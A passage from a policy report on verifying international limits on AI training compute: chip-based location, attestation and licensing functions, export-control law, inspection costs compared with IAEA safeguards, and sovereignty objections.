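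That precision suits export controls, which usually need to establish whether a chip has left Malaysia for China. A treaty verifier would more often want to know whether a chip in China was still in its declared building. To place it within a kilometre, the verifier would have to account for every delay to within about 7 millionths of a second, and signing a message can take longer than that. The server would have to stand in or beside the data hall, and inspectors would need to be sure nobody had moved it.

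A fast reply proves that a chip is near only if its key has stayed inside it, since anyone who extracted the key could sign replies from somewhere else. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a congested network or an uncooperative owner can delay any signal. A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, switched off, in storage or abroad. Even a fast reply doesn't show who is using the chip, because a customer in Shenzhen can rent a processor in Malaysia.

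### Reporting and restricting what a chip does

Workload attestation would let a verifier check what a chip is running. The maker builds a secret key into the hardware at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that the maker has signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. It then calculates a short code, or fingerprint, from the firmware and the program it is about to run, and signs the fingerprint with the secret key. The verifier compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs. It learns which chip loaded which program without seeing the model or the data.

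Nvidia's H100 already has most of these parts, because cloud customers wanted to hide their work from the cloud company. Ansari reports that the feature does not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, whereas frontier training runs use thousands. He adds that Nvidia has indicated a later generation will cover them. A fingerprint also shows only whether two programs are identical. Someone must still read the approved program and decide what it does, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem when the operator has disguised the code.

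A use licence is a signed permit that a chip needs to keep working. Each computation is deducted from an allowance, and when the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the issuer sends a new permit. The issuer receives a renewal request but need not learn anything about the chip's work. The researcher James Petrie has designed a version with thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, each able to halt part of it. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of these circuits would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Another design, described by the American research institute RAND, would cut a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired.

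Licences could limit how much computing a government can do after it breaks an agreement and expels inspectors. Suppose each licence allows thirty days of work at peak speed, which is 2.6 × 10²¹ operations for an H100. A government that broke the agreement just after a renewal could still get 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations from 100,000 chips before the licences ran out. That is about a quarter of the highest proposed ceiling, but 260 times the lowest. One-day licences would reduce the total to 8.6 × 10²⁴, but the issuer could then halt a country's data centres within a day, either deliberately or because its own computers had failed.

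Chips could be built to limit their own links to other chips, a restriction that inspectors could otherwise impose on cables. In a design that RAND calls a "fixed set", each chip would communicate at full speed only with a group of chips authorised in advance. One proposal, which began with a Commerce Department request for comment, would hold traffic outside the group below 1 gigabyte a second. This is the least intrusive of the five functions because the chip would send no reports.

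Newer training methods may make such a limit useless. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, a model whose developers combined the work of distant computers only once every 38 minutes. An update for a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at two bytes each, is 20 gigabytes. Sending it at 1 gigabyte a second takes 20 seconds, less than 1% of 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier models. No published analysis shows what speed limit would stop frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific computing.

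FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would bring the other functions together. Petrie and colleagues propose a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. All instructions and data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which would check them against rules the parties had agreed on. It would produce a signed record or stop the work. The parties would learn the answers to agreed questions, such as how many operations a run used or whether it used a particular data set. Because the record could account for everything a chip did, it could also support a claim that the chip did not do something. If sensors detected an intrusion, the processor would erase its keys and could permanently disable the chip.

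Its designers are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but say early versions may have to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. Engineers can protect one enclosure more easily than thousands of small circuits, though a single flaw in it would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic went through a second processor.

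### How ready the functions are

Ansari rates mechanisms on a four-point scale. The rating is "currently deployable" if working prototypes or products exist, "near-term" if the mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if it has no clear route to being built. Several functions have two ratings because a version that works with a willing owner is much easier to build than one that withstands a hostile state.

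| Function | Easiest version | Version built into the chip or secure against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Software that times replies: near-term | Tamper-resistant hardware: requires R&D |
| Attestation | Existing cloud security features: near-term | Proof of workloads that a state cannot fake: requires R&D |
| Expiring licences | Legal licences and reporting, without the chip: currently deployable | Licences that the chip enforces: requires R&D |
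| Limits on links | Limits on equipment outside the chip: near-term | Limits in the chip: speculative |
| FlexHEG | None | Requires R&D |

The measures that Ansari rates as currently deployable all work outside the chip. They include cloud billing records, power monitoring, export controls and physical inspection. The functions that would help most with a treaty between rivals, such as counting operations on the chip, are among the least developed. Ansari based these ratings on published proposals, not tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

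They also date from April 2026, a month before Nvidia opened its location software to all its data-centre customers, so the easiest kind of location check is now in use. Ansari repeats an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop the harder functions, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If the companies began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have the functions between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then a larger share of the world's AI chips may come from factories that the United States and its allies cannot instruct.

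### Why evidence of tampering may be enough

The host government has the chips and can take as long as it likes to tamper with them. Nvidia designed the H100's security features for data centres where the cloud company and its customers share machines, and RAND notes that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

Ansari therefore asks for different levels of protection against different adversaries. A company trying to avoid a rule would mostly look for software weaknesses, which existing methods can largely prevent. A well-funded criminal group might attack some chips physically, so the aim is to make cheating cost more than obeying. A state has laboratories that can open a chip and study or alter its circuits, and no chip designer can promise to keep them out forever.

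However, a laboratory has to work on chips one at a time, and a forbidden run needs many. Even under the lowest proposed ceiling, a state might have to alter a thousand H100s without leaving a mark that an inspector could find on any of them. Ansari accepts that an attack by a state may succeed and asks that it leave evidence. The seals on nuclear containers work on the same principle.

Inspectors could look for this evidence by random sampling. If a government has altered 1,000 of 100,000 chips, examining 299 gives a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip, the same as for missing chips. If inspectors can recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, they need a sample of about 600. A thorough examination may destroy the chip, so owners could lose up to 0.6% of their stock in each inspection.

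Under this standard, hardware cannot replace inspectors. Somebody still has to visit the data centre and examine the chips, and if inspectors were expelled, the signed reports would become less trustworthy every week. Evidence also has no effect on a government that has already decided to leave the agreement openly, and only the labour of altering each chip would delay it.

### What is in use and what may become law

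Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a location function now in use. According to Nvidia (2026), the customer installs a program on each server, and the program sends readings on the chips to a service in Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia has published the program's code so that outsiders can check it. Tom's Hardware reports that the system estimates location partly from network delays, and that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the system cannot disable a chip.

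The service also checks signed statements that a chip is genuine and correctly configured, but only for the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, gets only the monitoring. Nvidia has not said when it will require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, or exactly how it will confirm location during an audit. Nvidia does not rely on the software alone, and said in its November announcement that it would also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

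To catch diversion, the verifier has to demand regular replies from the chips and treat a missing reply as a possible violation. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* recounts a Bloomberg report that Blackwell hardware had turned up in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the machines to a customer in Malaysia. A timing check from Singapore would have exposed the move only if somebody in Shanghai had kept the software running.

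Companies will accept that demand if they gain something from it. A manager at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a base in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the software if it helped customers there get approval for chips (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A government that wanted to cheat would not have that reason to accept it.

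The US Chip Security Act could make checks compulsory for exported chips, though those checks would not necessarily be built into the chips. The original bill counted physical security measures as a "chip security mechanism". A draft submitted to the House Rules Committee (2025) in August would have required a mechanism "that permits location verification" within a year. By March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had settled on requiring reliable verification of whether a chip had been illegally diverted. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this version accepts periodic audits, which operators can prepare for if they can predict them.

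The committee approved that version 42 to 0. The version does not require companies to install location tracking or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), and it lets the Commerce Department waive some requirements that would harm American competitiveness.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an interview in which Congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could track its chips. Foster is a co-sponsor of the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. His account is still believable because Nvidia was already offering software that estimates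 a chip's location.

The act is still waiting on the annual defence bill. Eastland notes that Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. It would cover chips that leave the United States but would not help China verify the chips that stay.

The Commerce Department's new rule on remote access is already in force, though the department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The department's export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop restricted customers from using, in third countries, chips that they could not import (BIS 2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it applies to data centres that give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations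 a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and so scores about 16,000, which puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100s. At peak speed, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in about fifteen days.

The rule requires exporters to obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers and to treat a refusal to provide them as a warning sign. It places no requirements on the chip itself.

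### Who designs the chip and holds the keys

Suppose the United States and China agreed that every AI chip would sign a monthly statement of its location and use. Nvidia, an American company, designs its chips and signs their firmware, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей* describes how Nvidia's monitoring platform, Fleet Intelligence, checks that a chip is genuine using Nvidia's root certificates (the master records that vouch for every other key) and an Nvidia verification service. Chinese officials who received a valid statement from a chip in Ohio would therefore be relying on Nvidia, which has to obey American law. If Washington secretly ordered the company to sign altered firmware, the chips could send false reports with genuine signatures.

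The same problem would arise in reverse if Huawei designed the chip and held the keys, because Washington would trust the chip's signed reports little more than a Chinese government register. Hardware can replace trust in a government only when that government controls neither the chip's maker nor the keys. Export controls often meet this condition, because the United States is checking American-designed chips in countries such as Malaysia. An agreement between the United States and China would not meet it, because both countries design chips.

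Chipmakers need to be able to update firmware because researchers have repeatedly found flaws in security features of this kind, including SGX, Intel's system for isolating sensitive work on its processors. But whoever approves an update can also change what the chip reports. If nobody can update the chip, its flaws are permanent, and the owner may have to replace it when its cryptography becomes obsolete.

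Governments could share control instead. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence should need approval from all or a majority of a chosen group of governments. The same rule could apply to updates. If both the United States and China had to agree, either could block an urgent security fix. If a majority were enough, a government's own data centres could end up running under rules it had voted against. Ansari rates shared control as speculative, since nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when one government fails to respond.

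To address the trust problem, supporters of chip-based controls propose that rivals design the security functions together and publish the result. Open designs for the part of a chip that holds its keys already exist, and Petrie and colleagues recommend two of them, OpenTitan and Caliptra, for the guarantee processor. Publication lets every government's engineers check the design for flaws and hidden functions, but it does not show that the factory followed the design. Ansari considers a change made during design, packaging or manufacture the most serious threat from a state, because it would affect a whole production run.

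To guard against this, each side could pick finished chips at random, open them and compare their circuits with the published design. The sample could be small, because a function hidden in every chip would be in the first one they opened. Recognising it among 80 billion transistors would be the hard part, and Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its design as an open research problem. A guarantee processor could be much simpler than the AI chip beside it, and so easier to check, which is a good reason to put the trusted functions there. Miles Brundage and colleagues describe a top level of AI auditing that includes destructive tests of hardware samples and visits at short notice, but they say it is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

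If these methods work, each government would rely on its own engineers instead of a foreign company. That would be an improvement on a signed report from Nvidia or Huawei, but both companies would have to let their rivals examine part of their most valuable products.

### Chips that lack the functions

These controls don't help with chips already in use unless the chips have the right features. In June 2026, the Senate Banking Committee published a letter listing cases in which the US Justice Department alleges that people diverted Nvidia products. One case involves exports and attempted exports of $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and another involves $510 million worth of servers. Fleet Intelligence can monitor chips of the H100 and H200 generation but can't attest them, and whoever has any smuggled chips has no reason to install the software.

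Older chips may quickly become a small share of the world's computing power. If Nvidia's shipments tripled every year, as they nearly did in 2025, each year's output would be twice that of all earlier years combined. Older chips would then supply a third of the world's computing power a year after a function became standard on new chips, and a ninth after two years. But the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents now in use are 200 times as many as a four-month training run at the highest proposed ceiling would need.

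Chips made in China would lack the functions unless Beijing ordered its manufacturers to include them. Since Huawei now supplies more new computing power in China than Nvidia does, controls in American chips would miss most of what China is adding. An agreement would have to cover Huawei's designs from the start, and foreign engineers would have to examine them.

Baker and colleagues suggest either replacing insecure chips or attaching devices to them, such as network taps and power sensors for inspectors. They classify FlexHEG as one of these devices, because engineers could fit some versions to existing hardware. Making a simple device does not require the most advanced factories, so each side could make its own copies from a shared design and keep its own keys. The same device could monitor an Nvidia chip in Virginia and a Huawei chip in Inner Mongolia, and neither government would have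 to trust the other's chip maker. But technicians would need physical access to every chip, and the strongest versions would still need new hardware around the chip.

They could fit the devices only to chips they knew about. A location server has the same limitation, because it can detect that a chip has stopped replying only if the chip has been registered with it. Both methods therefore first need a list of serial numbers, from a government's register or a factory count.

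## What each approach would cost

Compiling and checking that list would take people and money. Nuclear safeguards give a rough idea of how much, because the IAEA publishes its budget and the time its inspectors spend in the field.

### What nuclear inspection costs

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million goes to nuclear verification. Member states froze the total at its 2025 level, cutting €51 million from the agency's proposal for the two years. The EU (2026) told the agency's budget committee in May that repeated freezes "entail real cuts" while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards keeps growing. Voluntary contributions pay for some further work, so safeguards cost more than the regular budget shows.

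IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,500 days in the field in 2021 and more than 14,000 in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International's reports on those years. In 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites, by the IAEA's count. For 2025, the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* gives nearly 3,000 activities at more than 1,400 sites. The agency is carrying out about the same number of activities at more sites, and spends an average of ten or eleven days a year at each.

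Dividing the verification budget by 14,000 days in the field gives about €12,000 a day, or $14,000 if a euro is worth $1.15. Besides the inspector's pay, that has to cover the laboratories, cameras, satellite images and analysts behind each visit.

The number of inspectors is less clear. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, says there are about 800. If so, they would average fewer than 18 days a year each in the field, so the figure probably includes staff who seldom visit a plant. The agency has about 2,500 employees in all, according to CNN.

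### How much inspection a state has to accept

INFCIRC/153 caps the routine inspection of each nuclear plant. The IAEA counts this in person-days, each of which gives one inspector up to eight hours of access, and treats 300 of them as a person-year. A reactor or sealed store can receive at most a sixth of a person-year, or 50 days. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the limit is

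Maximum person-days a year = 30 × √E

E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in "effective kilograms". This unit gives more weight to material that is closer to being usable in a bomb. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the mass is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a kilogram at 20% counts as 0.04 effective kilograms.

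If a plant processes 900 kilograms of plutonium a year, inspectors can spend up to 900 person-days there, or three person-years, because the limit is 30 person-days times the square root of the kilograms. Processing four times as much would only double the limit. But if the owner split the original 900 kilograms equally between four plants, each would have a limit of 450 person-days, for a total of 1,800. The same material takes more work to inspect when it is spread over more sites, and the same would be true of chips.

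Other plants follow a less demanding rule of 100 days plus 0.4 times E, the number of effective kilograms. A factory that makes 500 tonnes of reactor fuel a year at 4% enrichment handles 800 effective kilograms, so its limit is 420 days. A site with no more than five effective kilograms can have only one routine inspection a year.

These are upper limits, and paragraph 81(b) lets the agency do less where a state keeps good accounts. Euratom goes further by sharing the work. Under a 1992 arrangement, it and the IAEA pool instruments and laboratories and avoid sending two inspectors where one is enough. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes similar help from other national and regional authorities, which supply cameras for joint use and write software to analyse the data. Others pay part of what the agency saves. For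 example, the European Commission pays the Euratom inspectors, who still have to visit the plants.

The agency can also save effort by deciding where a state would be most likely to cheat. Its analysts identify the ways each state could obtain bomb material, estimate how long each would take, and concentrate on those that would take two years or less. The agency has applied its latest version of this method to 45 states that have an Additional Protocol and where it has found no sign of undeclared material. The number of expected visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them, but the overall change was very small. This suggests that good national accounts won't necessarily make inspection cheap.

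### An estimate for data centres

The cost of inspecting data centres depends on how many there are and how long inspectors stay. Most of the proposals fall into one of three levels of effort.

Under light checking of a national registry, two inspectors might visit each site for two days, three times a year. That is 12 inspector-days a year per site, close to the IAEA's average. If the pair need ten minutes to find a chip, read its serial number and look for tampering, they can check about 290 chips a year at each site. That is almost the 299 needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap when 1% of the chips are missing.

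A second option relies on cameras and seals, with two inspectors visiting for two days every month. This takes 48 inspector-days a year, just under the IAEA's limit for a reactor. The third keeps two inspectors on duty at all hours. With three shifts a day, 365 days a year, that comes to 2,190 inspector-days. If each inspector works 220 days a year, a site needs ten.

The IAEA's rate of $14,000 a day is a reasonable basis for estimating the cost of the first two options. It is too high for resident inspectors, who don't fly in for each shift and whose overnight stays don't add laboratory work. The table assumes $300,000 a year for each resident, including housing and support, or $3 million a year for ten residents at a site. At the IAEA's rate, residents would cost about ten times as much.

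| Smallest site covered | Operations it could perform in four months | Sites assumed | Registry checks, per year | Cameras and monthly visits, per year | Resident inspectors, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 10²⁷ | 200 | $34 million | $130 million | $600 million |
| 10 MW | 10²⁶ | 1,000 | $170 million | $670 million | $3 billion |
| 1 MW | 10²⁵ | 5,000 | $840 million | $3.4 billion | $15 billion |
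| 100 kW | 10²⁴ | 20,000 | $3.4 billion | $13 billion | $60 billion |

The number of sites is the weakest part of this estimate. Epoch AI's 99 known sites hold about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, so there would be about 215 if the rest were in sites of the same average size. Koopmanschap and Barten's range of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts comes from a 2023 study, which also estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 100 kilowatts. The number above 1 megawatt lies between those ranges, so 5,000 is a guess. The study counted all data centres, including many with no AI chips, but it missed many in China and many that companies run for themselves, and operators have built more since.

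The budget, field days and site counts for 10 megawatts and 100 kilowatts come from published work. The length of visits, shifts, inspectors' pay and exchange rate are assumptions, and all the totals depend on them. Halving the time spent at each site would halve the cost of registry checks, but no plausible change to the assumptions would remove the difference between the top and bottom rows.

At the largest sites, inspection would cost little compared with the data centre itself. At Epoch's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt data centre costs $3.8 billion, or $760 million a year if its equipment lasts five years. Ten resident inspectors would add 0.4% to that annual cost, and registry checks about 0.02%. Cost is therefore a weak objection to even the most intrusive monitoring under a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations.

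An inspector costs the same at a small site, however, so inspection adds proportionally more to the cost as sites get smaller. Resident inspectors would add about 4% to the annual cost of a 10-megawatt site and 39% at 1 megawatt. At 100 kilowatts they would cost four times as much as the computers. Stationing ten people at a site with 100 chips would be unreasonable, and two visiting inspectors could check every chip there in about two days. But one visit a year to each of 20,000 sites would cost $1.1 billion, nearly six times what the IAEA spends on verifying the world's nuclear material.

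The parties would have to keep lowering the ceiling as algorithms improve, so an agreement that was cheap to verify at signing could become expensive to verify within a few years.

The usual answer is to move the chips from small sites into fewer, larger ones, as the MIRI draft treaty would require. Two gigawatts of equipment spread over 20,000 sites of 100 kilowatts would fit into 200 sites of 10 megawatts. Resident inspectors would then cost $600 million a year instead of $60 billion. But the owners would need new buildings, power supplies and cooling. Epoch's figures imply about $12 billion per gigawatt for everything except servers and networks, so the move could cost $24 billion. The move would pay for itself within a year compared with putting resident inspectors at every small site, but would take about seven years compared with registry checks.

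The number of chip factories does not depend on the ceiling. Stationing ten resident inspectors at each of 40 plants would cost $120 million a year and cover the most advanced fabrication plants and a similar number of packaging and memory plants. That is less than the annual cost of checking a registry of sites above 10 megawatts, and it would give inspectors an independent record of every new chip those plants made. Factory monitoring would be good value under any of the proposed ceilings, even for an agreement that relied on national registries for everything else.

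### Costs outside the inspectorate's budget

A national registry costs the international body little, partly because the government does more of the work. A country with 100 large sites could send two officials to each site for two days a month. That would take 4,800 person-days a year, or about 22 full-time staff, plus the people who run the database. With 5,000 sites, the visits would take about 1,100 staff.

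The first inventory would be the largest job. If the world's AI computing power consists of about ten million physical chips, and a pair of officials needs ten minutes for each, a complete count would take 1,900 people one year. Most servers hold eight chips, so the work would shrink considerably if officials could check a whole server at once. Governments could also start with random samples, but the opening balance would be less reliable.

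Data-centre operators might lose more money from inspections than the inspectors cost. Stopping a 100-megawatt site for one day wastes about $2.1 million of equipment time, twelve times the annual cost of light registry checks there. Inspectors could reduce this loss by checking chips during scheduled maintenance, but operators can prepare more easily for a predictable visit. Cameras do not interrupt the work. The IAEA reports that its surveillance systems, electronic seals and other field instruments were available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025.

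Checking what the chips compute would cost more. Re-running 59 of 1,000 stretches of a four-month run on 100,000 H100s would use equipment time worth about $15 million. If the checking computers had to keep pace with the run, inspectors would need about 5,900 chips of their own in a facility both sides trusted. Such a 6-megawatt centre would cost about $225 million. Harack and colleagues propose a similar mutually verified data centre, together with simple verification hardware in the places where companies train models. They expect some agreements to need "major investments" but think governments could have such a system within a few years with a serious effort.

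The engineering cost of building controls into new chips looks small. If a company spent $500 million on the design (an assumption) and sold seven million chips in a year, the functions would add about $70 to each. An H100, with its share of the server and network, costs around $26,000 by Epoch's figures. A company with a hundredth of those sales would add about $7,000 per chip, a heavy burden for China's smaller chip designers. Governments could lower this cost by sharing one published design.

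Lost speed matters more than design costs. A guarantee processor that slowed every chip by 1% would cost about $7.6 million a year at a 100-megawatt site, more than twice the cost of ten resident inspectors. Across the 20 million H100 equivalents in use, a 1% loss would be worth about $1.5 billion a year. That could still be worth paying under a strict ceiling, because a function in the chip costs the same per chip at a small site as at a large one. Under a loose ceiling, inspectors would be cheaper. Inspectors are also available now, while the harder chip functions will take several years to develop and several more to spread.

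Fitting devices to existing chips would avoid part of the wait. At an assumed $500 per chip, protecting 20 million H100s would cost $10 billion, or about 2% of what their owners paid for the hardware. Replacing them all would cost more than $500 billion. There are fewer than 20 million physical chips, but technicians would have to open every server, and some devices might need replacing if researchers found a flaw.

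Governments would pay for intelligence under any of the three approaches, since none of them can detect an undeclared data centre by itself. Governments already watch each other's computing industries and would keep doing so without an agreement, so the comparison should include only the additional effort. That effort would grow quickly under a strict ceiling, as analysts moved from examining a few hundred large buildings to following up tips about warehouses and offices.

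### Who pays

Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA and the inspected state each pay for their own work. The IAEA reimburses a state only for extraordinary expenses that it requested and agreed to in advance, and it pays for any additional measurements or samples that its inspectors request. A state outside the IAEA must reimburse the agency in full. An AI agreement that copied these rules would leave operators and governments to pay for stopped computers and national inspectors, unless the agreement treated those costs as extraordinary.

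The inspectorate would still need its own income, which can be as uncertain as the IAEA's. The United States and China are together supposed to pay 45% of the IAEA's annual budget, The Korea Times reports, but both have increasingly failed to pay on time. When the EU commented on the agency's 2025 accounts, unpaid contributions had reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of the amount due for that year. In June 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said it would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon.

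Members more than two years in arrears can lose their votes, but a government can do considerable damage before then. The agency has proposed raising its reserve to a twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million, which would cover less than a third of the unpaid contributions.

The United States and China would probably be both the largest funders of an AI inspectorate and the countries it most needed to inspect. Either could weaken it by paying late, and other governments might take years to agree that the delay was deliberate.

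A fee on each new chip would be harder to withhold. At $100 per chip and seven million chips sold a year, it would raise $700 million, enough to pay for resident inspectors at the 200 largest sites and most of the cost of monitoring the factories. But the money would pass through the few companies that make the chips, and a government that controlled one of them could order it not to pay.

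## Sovereignty, secrets, and what Washington and Beijing would accept

An inspectorate with a secure income would still need permission to work, and governments have several separate reasons for refusing it.

### Four objections and the designs they hit

Some governments object to foreign officials exercising power on their territory. This objection applies most to direct monitoring, especially by resident inspectors who can enter a data hall at any hour, seal a crate or hold up a shipment. Most countries reserve such powers for their own police and customs officers. A national registry mostly avoids the problem because the host government's own officials demand records and open server cabinets, while foreign officials come as visitors.

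Secrecy is a different worry, and it grows with how much inspectors try to learn. A count of chips shows a rival how many a company or an army has and where they are. Competitors could use that information, and in a war an enemy could use the locations of a country's largest clusters to choose targets. Checking what the chips compute exposes far more, since repeating part of a training run requires the program, the data and a copy of the model. The secrecy objection is therefore strongest against network taps and re-running, whoever operates them, while attestation should reveal the least.

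The main complaint against American export-control schemes is that they treat countries unequally. A register of exported chips kept in Washington would show the United States which chips Malaysia has without telling Malaysia about chips in the United States. Even identical rules can have unequal effects, as with a treaty that froze every country's stock of chips and so preserved the American lead over China.

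The objection to controls built into the chips is that they make a country depend on a rival's technology. Whoever issues expiring licences could shut down another country's computers in a crisis. A camera or a seal creates much less dependence, because the host can test it and the computers keep running if it fails.

Negotiators need to know which objection they face, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Exchanging equal numbers of inspectors would address complaints of unequal treatment but wouldn't make secrets any safer. Covering the equipment protects secrets, but foreign inspectors are still on site.

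### What nuclear inspectors gave up to get in

In the late 1960s, West German and Japanese companies feared that inspectors would pass their methods to competitors in the countries with nuclear weapons, whose plants the Non-Proliferation Treaty left uninspected. Engineers at the Karlsruhe research centre argued that instruments at a few well-chosen points could replace people walking around a plant. The diplomats who drafted the model safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971 adopted this and other concessions, each of which makes some kind of cheating harder to find.

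A state may refuse individual inspectors. The IAEA sends the name, nationality and grade of each person it proposes, and the state has thirty days to accept or object. If it objects, the agency must propose someone else, and the agency's board considers the matter only when repeated refusals obstruct inspections. A state can also withdraw an acceptance, as Iran did in September 2023 with several of the agency's enrichment specialists. Grossi said this removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. After such a withdrawal, the agency may make as many visits as before but be less likely to notice something odd. Refusals would weaken an AI inspectorate more, because few people can judge from a cluster's traffic whether its operator is training a model, and many of them work for American or Chinese companies. If each government refused the other's citizens,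 the inspectorate would have to find its experts elsewhere or train them.

Routine inspections take place only at agreed points. A state can also ask for a separate accounting area around any process step it considers commercially sensitive. Inspectors then measure what goes in and out but don't see what happens in between. Iraq exploited such limits on access when it did secret work in buildings close to those that inspectors entered. The arrangement would work fairly well for counting chips, since inspectors at every door of a closed hall could record the serial number of each chip that passed. But they would learn nothing about what the chips were doing, and the operator could connect them by fibre to other chips in the next building.

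The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and apart from limited reports to its board it may not pass on what it learns about a state. It must also be prepared to read especially sensitive design documents on the state's premises and leave them there, so analysts in Vienna can't compare them with documents from another plant. In an AI agreement, this restriction could hide a training run split between several sites, because the records from each site might look harmless on their own. Confidentiality also requires other governments to accept the agency's conclusion without seeing the evidence. Canada may be content with that, but the United States and China would have far more at stake and would probably demand each other's data directly, as the United States and Russia did under New START.

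A concession on military work would weaken an AI agreement most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear weapons but not nuclear-powered submarines, so a state may remove nuclear material from safeguards while using it for a permitted military purpose. The state must promise not to use the material in weapons and tell the agency how much is outside safeguards, but it need not reveal anything classified. No state has used this provision. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, may be among the first.

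Both armed forces would want a similar exemption for chips. Fuel inside a submarine reactor is difficult to reach, but an army that had withdrawn chips to analyse drone footage could use them for a training run the same afternoon. The parties could limit this risk by capping the number of chips withdrawn. About 32,000 H100s at peak speed would need a year to perform 10²⁷ operations, so an exemption for 30,000 would be tolerable under the highest proposed ceiling. Under the lowest, 10²⁴, the cap would be about 32 chips, which no army would accept.

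### Covering the secrets during a visit

The Chemical Weapons Convention has some of the most detailed rules for managed access. Before a challenge inspection, the host may clear papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample tests to chemicals on the treaty's lists, so that inspectors don't learn what else the samples contain. It may also restrict how many buildings inspectors enter, but the inspectors choose which ones. If the host blocks access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item is unrelated to the suspected violation.

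Arms inspectors have worked this way with nuclear missiles. Under New START, the hosts could cover the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. The covers hid the warheads' design, which was secret, but not their number, which the treaty limited.

Counting chips would be similar. Inspectors could read out serial numbers from their list, and staff could bring the servers containing those chips to a bare side room. There, the inspectors would check the numbers without seeing the racks, cables or cooling. The operator would have to shut the servers down first, and an inspector would have to watch the route so that nobody could bring in a chip from another building.

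Limiting the number of halls inspectors may enter lowers their chance of finding undeclared chips, and they can calculate by how much. Suppose a site has 40 halls, two of which hold undeclared chips, and the inspectors may choose ten to enter. They have a 44% chance of choosing at least one of the two. After three visits with a fresh choice of halls each time, the chance rises to about 83%, if the operator leaves the chips where they are.

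Checking use is harder because what inspectors need to know, which is what a program is doing, is closely tied to what the company wants to keep secret. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a comparable problem between 1996 and 2002, when they tried to find a way to inspect plutonium from dismantled weapons. Their instrument measured the plutonium behind a barrier and showed only a green or a red light for each agreed question. Each side had to be sure that the machine gave correct results and recorded nothing extra. They built prototypes but never brought the system into use. A machine that re-ran a piece of training and showed a green light would have to meet the same two requirements while making a much more complicated measurement.

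### Two governments that safeguards never bound

The IAEA offered its concessions to states that had renounced nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The treaty doesn't require any of them to accept safeguards. All five later made "voluntary offers", agreements under which the agency may inspect some of their civil plants.

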